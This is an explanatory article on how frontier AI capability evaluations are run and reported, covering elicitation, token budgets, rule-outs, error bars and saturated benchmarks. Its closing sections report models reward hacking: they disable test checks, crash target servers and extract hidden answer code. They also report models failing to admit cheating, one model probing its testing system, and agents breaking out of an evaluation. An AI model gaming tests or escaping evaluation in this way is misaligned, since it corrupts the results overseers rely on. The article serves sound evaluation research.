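# How AI capability evaluations are reported, and what happens when they saturate

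## What does a capability evaluation measure, and what is decided on its result?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. Many evaluations test ordinary skills such as programming or mathematics. Others test skills that could help someone do great harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers and governments use the results of these harm-related tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

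*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates tests of a model's capability from tests of how it tends to act. It points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous even though it may be doing just what it was trained to do.

In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring performance, including the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and how the evaluator reports the result. A benchmark is one part of that process. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators can give to many models.

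### One evaluation from start to finish

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide how dangerous a new model, GPT-6 Astra, would be in the hands of a hacker. Its policy describes a level of hacking skill called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. (A hardened system is one whose makers have added extra defences.) A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The evaluation started from the question of whether Astra could do either of these things.

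That is too broad to test directly, so evaluators choose narrower tasks to represent it. OpenAI, for example, used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, Astra received the faulty source code for each flaw, a short description, the eventual fix and the usual debugging tools, and had to turn the flaw into a working attack.

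A language model only reads and writes text. To attack anything it needs a harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let it run a command, look at the output and try something else. OpenAI ran its most demanding hacking tests with the harness from Codex, its coding product, with web access and up to 64 subagents working on parts of the problem. Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness, budget or further training. Evaluators sometimes do this badly. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

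The evaluator also has to decide when to end an attempt. One way is to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models process. Such caps keep tests affordable and comparable. In ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 challenges, OpenAI capped the tokens but set no time limit.

A model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. They can then report the average success rate or whether the model succeeded at least once, and the two results can differ widely. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. ExploitBench credits a model with whatever it achieved in any of five attempts, which seems right for this risk because an attacker can keep trying. Irregular, a security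 company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported both measures for ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%.

A program grades ExploitBench by checking for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. If any of the five attempts at a flaw achieves the last of these, the model scores 100% on that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the number of different signs seen across the five attempts, divided by 16. The overall score is the average over the 41 flaws, so a model that scored 100% on 40 of them and showed eight signs on the last would score 98.8%.

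Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

OpenAI checked the score before making a claim from it, because the flaws in the test were old and Astra could have seen them in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled another from 2024 and used that instead. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI then built a new set of 20 more recent V8 flaws, on which Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. The browser attack worked after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

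### Can, cannot, and better than

The easiest claim to support is that a model *can* do something. One success is enough, provided that somebody has checked how the model achieved it and that the task resembles the real danger. Even then, the claim is usually broader than the success. Astra's attacks show that it could defeat one browser and one operating system, but the first of OpenAI's two conditions refers to "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main test. OpenAI's finding looks like a cautious reading of strong but incomplete evidence. If it is wrong, the main harm is that safety checks slow down some legitimate work.

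Evaluators describe a score as a lower bound on a model's ability, because a success shows that the model can do a task but not how much more it can do. OpenAI says this of all its tests for dangerous capabilities in Astra, noting that other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different harness could bring out behaviour that its testers did not see.

Showing that a model *cannot* do something is much harder than showing that it can. For a dangerous capability, this conclusion is called a rule-out, and it requires an upper bound on what the model can do. A failed task does not provide one, because the model may have had the skill but run out of tokens, struggled with a poor harness or refused. Evaluators have to exclude each of these explanations.

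Refusals are the simplest to deal with. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge that a biological attack would require. It set the warning mark at 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63.33%, below that mark, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Another method is to test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse.

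A larger computing budget lets the test run for longer. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends plotting the score against the computing budget. If the score is still rising when the evaluator stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the test is easier than the dangerous act and the act seems to depend on the same skill. OpenAI showed Astra laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and had it predict the rest. The company reasoned that designing a new pathogen is a more open-ended problem, so poor predictions suggest limited ability to design one. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, below the warning threshold of 0.60. The reasoning is sensible, but the conclusion depends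 heavily on the threshold, which came from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says that setting it was difficult.

A claim that one model is better than another requires equal conditions, with the same tasks, grading and budget, and comparable effort at elicitation. It does not require an upper bound on what either model can do. OpenAI changed the ExploitBench scoring between Sol and Astra in a way that slightly raised results, so the figure in Sol's original system card cannot be fairly compared with Astra's. The budget also affects the ranking. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a tight cap makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. The tasks must also leave room for a difference to appear. On a new internal test with 22 targets, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one, a difference that is clear without statistical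 analysis. If both models had broken all 22, the test would not have shown which was stronger.

Developers can also use comparisons to decide whether a model is safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one they have already judged safe to release. If it does, they may treat the new model as safe too. This method takes little effort, but it only works for models that lag behind the best.

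### What developers decide

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and specifies what happens when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had such policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

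The thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, not what it must score on a test. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the filters, continual searches for ways around these safeguards, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

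These decisions follow an if-then rule: if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have the matching safeguards in place. A developer can add safeguards as a precaution without settling whether the model has reached the threshold, but leaving them off requires a rule-out, which is a finding that the model is below it. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it determined that neither model reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, so the safeguards for that level were not required.

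Astra's biology results show how such a decision works now. OpenAI treats the model as High and keeps the matching safeguards, but does not treat it as Critical because it scored below the warning mark on all four tests for that level. It was far below the mark on two of them. On another, which tested how well it could predict the assembly of altered viruses, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI regards its scores as lower bounds, yet also uses low scores as evidence of an upper limit on capability. That is defensible where the gap is wide and the testers tried hard. It is harder to defend at 0.528, because a better harness might close much of the gap.

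When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a cautious reading of the rule calls for safeguards even though the capability has not been confirmed. OpenAI followed this reading with Astra's hacking ability. On August 7, it wrote that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical. It tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

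Over the same year, Anthropic became less confident in judging that its models were below its capability thresholds. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling out this level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult". In June it placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold for help with novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. By November it had declared the AI-research threshold met. Its filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases that decision on the progress Anthropic expects from future models rather than on a test result. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain of that.

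### Tests that stop too early and tests that become too easy

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so evaluators often convert results into a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a stated probability. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

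AISI estimated that the best models had a time horizon of roughly two hours on its short hacking tasks when it allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when it allowed 50 million. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, and might have reported that the capability was ruled out. The budget can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 30% with a larger budget, which could be enough to cross one. The longer runs cost about $10 each on average, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

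A test can also be too easy to measure what a model can do. In May 2026 AISI tried to estimate time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but both models succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, which ran up to 12 hours, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. The estimates had very large upward error bars because the tasks couldn't show whether the true figures were slightly or much higher. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score near its maximum. It can then no longer be used to rule out a capability, because it has no tasks left that they fail. For Astra, OpenAI had already retired both tests it had relied on to identify High hacking ability, and it was considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests.

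## When is a score only a lower bound?

A success shows that a model has a skill, but a failure may show only that the attempt was poor or too short. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that testing cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have seen its best performance.

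GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting such flaws. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, where it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% score was therefore only a lower bound, and treating it as the model's limit would have understated its ability by a factor of 14.

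The argument that a score is only a lower bound is strongest against the claim that no one could ever get a model to do something. Developers often need a narrower claim about what a particular kind of attacker could get the model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could support this narrower claim in principle, provided that evaluators are better than the attackers at elicitation, but they doubt that evaluators are today. They are even more pessimistic about a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, since it might use skills that no tester had elicited.

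### Getting more out of the same model

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists the usual techniques. A prompt can ask the model to plan before it acts, or to split the task into parts. Tools such as a command line let it run code and see the results. The evaluator can have the model produce several answers and keep the best one, or have several copies criticise one another's work. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

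Long hacking attempts also need context compaction, because they soon produce more text than a model can take in at once. The harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by the model. AISI used compaction in its large-budget tests so that models could make use of the extra tokens.

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. This can remove refusals or teach the model to use its tools properly. It matters most when an attacker could do the same, for instance if someone has stolen the model.

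An evaluator who rewrites the prompt after every failure will gradually fill it with hints for those particular tasks, and the score will then be a poor guide to performance on others. Evaluators therefore tune on one set of tasks, the development set, and measure on another, the test set. METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, published guidelines for doing this in 2024. Under these guidelines, a much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning that the tuning has gone too far.

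The guidelines also cover how to handle each failure. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and a simple fix would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and an answer that the model submits unchecked with most of its budget left. Evaluators may correct these failures even on the test set, either by fixing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. When a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, evaluators should try to improve it on the development set but leave such failures on the test set uncorrected. Some failures fall between these two types, such as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators could tell it to hurry, but that might hurt its performance elsewhere. METR described its advice as informed guesswork and had not yet carried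 out a full evaluation using it.

METR's current routine is similar. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use a small development set to choose a harness, then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. They look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the task, and check whether the token budget was large enough. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

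### What happens when the budget grows

The simplest way to elicit more capability is to let the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports AISI's broadest test of how longer runs affect scores. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, took five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For the other two, which test hacking, the team reused earlier AISI results from ten models on a set of short tasks and from five on a long simulated attack called The Last Ones.

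Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions. On the five main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the testers ran each benchmark under two feedback conditions. In the first, the system told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the second, the system told it whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. (On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the system gave a score instead.) A separate model stopped an attempt when the last few answers were all essentially the same. The hacking tests used only the second condition.

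The team then plotted each model's score against the tokens it had used to get a capability curve. They counted a curve as levelled off if, at the end of the range, it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That means the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Models still improving at the end |
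|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One of six without feedback, two with it |
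| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 71 | Varies | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack) | 1 | Varies | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five |

Where the usual token budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. On TerminalBench, the extra tokens added little even though every model was still improving, because the budget rose only from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gain on FrontierMath is large but uncertain, because it varied widely between models and there were only 12 problems, each worth more than eight percentage points.

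HealthBench is the clear counterexample. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and giving them hundreds of times as many made almost no difference. A doctor-like answer to a patient's question may depend mostly on what the model already knows, and the models had no tools to check their work. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can run its code or try its attack and see the result. McFadyen and colleagues caution that an unsuitable harness or the limits of the grading model could also have flattened the curves.

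On HealthBench, a single long attempt gained nothing from more tokens. But when the team divided the same total token budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of tasks on which a model beat the median score rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with a split budget because each attempt was too short. A flat curve is therefore evidence about only one way of spending tokens, and evaluators should try another before they call the score a ceiling.

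Work outside AISI also suggests that a score can be only a lower bound. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 when given 45 minutes and 0.541 on the same tasks when given 180. The shorter limit lowered its score because an agent can learn how hard its draft is only by running the other model on it, and 45 minutes left too little time to do that and adjust the draft.

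A larger token budget does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an international testing exercise, found almost no benefit in going from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million on the hacking tasks that its models could solve. However, a doubling is a small step on curves that AISI plots in factors of ten. In the same exercise, the share of failed attempts that had hit the token limit on Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, ranged from 19% to 81%. This share is easy to check, and if most failures ended at the limit, the limit may have caused them. A model that stopped early with tokens to spare needs a different remedy, such as a better harness.

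In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), scores on Cybench again rose with spending. On a benchmark of defensive security work, however, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used, which is a good reason not to treat heavy spending as a sign of skill. This comparison between models does not show whether Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a larger budget, which would make its reported score only a lower bound.

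### Why a cap hides the longest tasks

AISI's hacking results show the effect of token budgets most clearly. In its tests with Irregular, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so models keep improving over a wide range of budgets, but each similar gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

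The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, so it can measure partial progress. With a budget of 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens and found gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get this improvement without special skill by paying for more tokens. In later results, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

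A token cap affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the number of tokens used with the time a skilled person takes. Even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, token use rose nearly in proportion to human time. Roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off long tasks but not short ones, and the long tasks determine how long a time horizon the evaluator reports.

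Individual models can depart considerably from this pattern, as GPT-5.5 did on AISI's longest hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 had trouble with only one of the six longest tasks under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, and solved that task on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

A tight budget cap had held down the best models' time horizon on the short hacking tasks, which rose from roughly two hours to 14 when AISI raised the cap. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI had to extend a fitted curve past its data. The increase itself is not in doubt, and another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

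The cap also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so raising the cap makes the trend steeper. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If progress is a steady doubling, a change of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

AISI still kept the low cap for its published trend so that it could compare new and old models under the same conditions. It also needed the cap because, without it, the newest models succeeded so often that their horizons could not be calculated. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, and AISI said that the cap understated what the models could do. But the same figure would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release, since an attacker has no reason to stay under the cap.

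### What a success costs

A low success rate may sound reassuring, but its importance depends on the price of trying again. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For independent attempts at a single task, the expected figure is

cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success.

Suppose an attempt costs $60 and succeeds 5% of the time. The expected cost of a success is $60 ÷ 0.05, or $1,200. That pays for 20 attempts, which have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who wanted a 95% chance would have to pay for 59 attempts, or $3,540. The $60 figure is on the high side, since no run in AISI's tests at 50 million tokens cost more than that. At the average of about $10 a run, the expected cost of a success would be $200.

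The calculation holds only if 5% is the chance of success on the task in question, but benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run only on the rest. At the extreme, a model with an average of 5% might solve one task in 20 every time and the other 19 never, so retrying would gain the attacker nothing. To distinguish this model from one that has a 5% chance on every task, evaluators need to run each task several times and record the results for each task separately.

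The cost per success depends on the token budget for each attempt. It is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong beyond repair. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. This seems right for estimating what an economical attacker would do, but it is less suitable for ruling out a capability. If a task needs 30 million tokens, no number of attempts at 10 million will solve it, so the budget with the lowest average cost may miss that task.

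### Help and money that a user may not have

A score is a lower bound on what the model can do with the help it received in the test. If a real user would not have that help, the score may overstate what the user can achieve.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 percentage points when the model learned whether its answer was right, and only nine when it did not. Whether the larger gain matters depends on whether someone using the model to cause harm would get similar feedback. Someone attacking a computer can usually see whether the attack has worked, so the feedback in AISI's hacking tests is fairly realistic. But someone following a model's advice on growing a virus has no program that immediately reports an error, so a large gain from feedback on biology questions would be weak evidence of a threat.

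Even in the condition without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, including one that the model later abandoned. A user with a dozen different answers, one of them right, would still have to work out which. When the team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small trial suggested that another model could pick out the best answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. The high scores were therefore not simply an artefact of the scoring, but a report on what an ordinary user would get should include the lower scores as well.

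A model might also reach its highest score only at a price that nobody would pay. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord took METR's cost figures for 2025 models and divided the cost of each task by the hours a person would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which was as much as a software engineer. An older OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour on its longest tasks. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

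Other evidence suggests that such cases are uncommon. In the note *Expenditure on Agents*, METR researcher Cunningham (2026) concludes that, for most tasks, agents can either do the work more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, evaluators will rarely find a dangerous skill that appears only at a very high price. AISI's budgets are consistent with this. AISI reports that a run of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and estimates that an expert would need 14 to 20 hours for The Last Ones. Even the $1,200 success in the example above cost only as much as ten hours of work at $120 an hour.

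Many benchmarks let models spend far less than a person would cost. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, cites WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Each problem would probably take a person a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars, but the agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The post proposes letting a model spend until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would.

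That second limit is sensible for ordinary work. METR (2026) has developed it into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Beyond that point, a company would do better to hire somebody. But a criminal group may not have that choice, because few experts would agree to help it, and a government that wants a weapon may not care about the price. Prices also fall, so a skill that is too expensive to misuse this year may be cheap the next. A high cost is therefore a good reason to report who could afford to use a dangerous capability, but not to report that the capability is absent.

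### How to report a rising curve

If the score is still climbing at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound, and the report must say so. For example, the report should say that the model solved at least 60% of the tasks with 50 million tokens and a named harness, not that its ability is 60%. An evaluator who tested only one budget has no trend to check and should use the same wording, unless other evidence, such as how the failed attempts ended, shows that more tokens would not have helped.

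In a note on ways to measure agents, METR (2026) accepts a single score when performance hardly changes with spending, given a reasonable budget. When larger budgets keep bringing large gains, it recommends a measure that takes those gains into account. Noam Brown goes further in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. He argues that single numbers hide trends that matter for safety, and calls for developers to update their safety frameworks to allow for realistic heavy use of computing.

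Evaluators often draw a curve of score against token budget from a single set of long runs, by counting how many tasks the model had solved after each number of tokens. METR points out that this is not the same as running the model separately at each budget. An agent that knows it has a week may begin with a thorough survey, while one that expects to stop after an hour would try the most likely idea first. The left side of the curve could therefore understate what the model can do on a small budget. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

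The main obstacle to raising budgets is cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a public leaderboard that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Evaluators cannot multiply every budget by ten as a precaution, so AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets". It would raise the budget until the model stops solving new, harder tasks, and treat any smaller budget as too small to judge the model by. AISI is also trying to predict the results of long runs from cheaper ones.

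Neither method is ready, and a minimum informative budget would soon be out of date. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the later ones kept improving. A budget that was ample for one model may be too small for its successor, so evaluators will have to find the minimum again for each new model. Even then, a flat curve supports ruling out a capability only for the harness and techniques that the evaluator tried. Changing the harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, and a larger token budget alone might never have done so.

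## What else can make a score too high or too low?

Every score depends partly on luck. A model that solves 90 tasks out of 100 might have solved 87 or 93 if the evaluator had picked a different 100 of the same kind. The standard error measures how large such differences usually are. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With 90 successes in 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 84% to 96%. A second model that solved 85 tasks out of another 100 might be just as good, because the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 4.7 points, almost as large as the five-point gap.

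### What a run of failures proves

This formula is useless for a model that never succeeds. It gives a standard error of zero, as though 20 failures proved that success was impossible. A better method is to find the highest success rate that could plausibly have produced nothing but failures. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

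95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 failures the limit is about 14%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers. A model with a true success rate of 14% would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so 20 failures are weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve. Even after 300 failures, the limit applies only to the same kind of task with the same harness and token budget.

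### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Both formulas assume that the results are independent, but six runs of the same task are not. A model does well on some tasks and fails others every time, as METR found with GPT-5.

Suppose a model always passes 10 of an evaluator's 30 tasks, always fails another 10, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Running each task once gives a standard error of about 9.1 points. Running each task six times gives 180 results but lowers the standard error only to 7.8 points, and more runs could never bring it below 7.5. Running 180 different tasks once each would bring it down to 3.7. Repeated runs average out the chance variation on each task, but the evaluator may still have picked 30 unusually easy or hard tasks. Anyone who put all 180 results from the repeated runs into the simple formula would report a standard error of 3.7 points, less than half the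 true figure.

METR allows for this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the time horizon many times on random samples of its tasks. The resulting intervals are wide. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Evaluators still need repeated runs to find out whether a model can occasionally do a particular dangerous task, but runs are expensive, and evaluators often waste them on tasks where the result is already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool AISI built to reduce this waste. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for each task and for the group of tasks as a whole. This interval is the range that probably contains the true success rate, given the data and some starting assumptions. The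 tool stops running a task or group when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points, or when more runs barely narrow it. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A rule like this is risky when successes are rare. A string of failures narrows the interval quickly, so the tool could stop just before a rare success occurs. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. This effectively turns a five-point target into a one-point target, which takes roughly 300 failures in a row to reach instead of about 60, according to the simple formula for zero successes.

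The safeguard can delay an early stop, but it cannot add runs to the plan, so an evaluator who planned only 20 runs will get no more than 20. Pilditch also warns that the intervals may be too narrow when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. The tool is a sensible way to save money on ordinary measurements. To rule out a dangerous capability, however, evaluators should first decide what success rate would be dangerous and then plan enough runs to exclude it.

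### Reward hacking

A score can be too high because it counts the wrong things as successes, and more data will not correct this. GPT-5.4 completed METR's tasks at a rate that implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this case when it asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

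Evaluators detect reward hacking by reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did in each run. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a search through the center's old transcripts. On one coding benchmark, models had passed tests by disabling the checks inside them. On CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit a known software flaw, some had crashed the target server instead. At least 4.8% of CVE-Bench runs succeeded through this kind of cheating, compared with 0.3% or less on the other two benchmarks they searched.

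There were too many transcripts for people to read by hand, so CAISI had other AI models review them first. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three reviewer models receive the transcript, a list of known cheats with examples, and the task designers' intended solution. Each rates its confidence that the tested model cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts an average of 5 or more as a detection. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable. METR also uses automatic flags, but several people check the flagged runs before METR changes a score.

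Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called this behaviour wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. CAISI counted successful cheating instead, so its numbers are not comparable with AISI's. Both institutes treat their counts as minimums because their monitors can miss cases.

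Some of what evaluators call cheating may come from unclear instructions. CAISI had not told models that they must use the specified flaw in CVE-Bench tasks, and has since added that rule to the prompt. But better instructions will not solve the whole problem. A setup error made one AISI task impossible, and a model tried so persistently to reach the testing system that it triggered a security alert. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a hacking evaluation.

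Once evaluators have found the hacked runs, they have to decide how to score them. The decision made an enormous difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. Sol had, for instance, extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer to a task. METR (2026) calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

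| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

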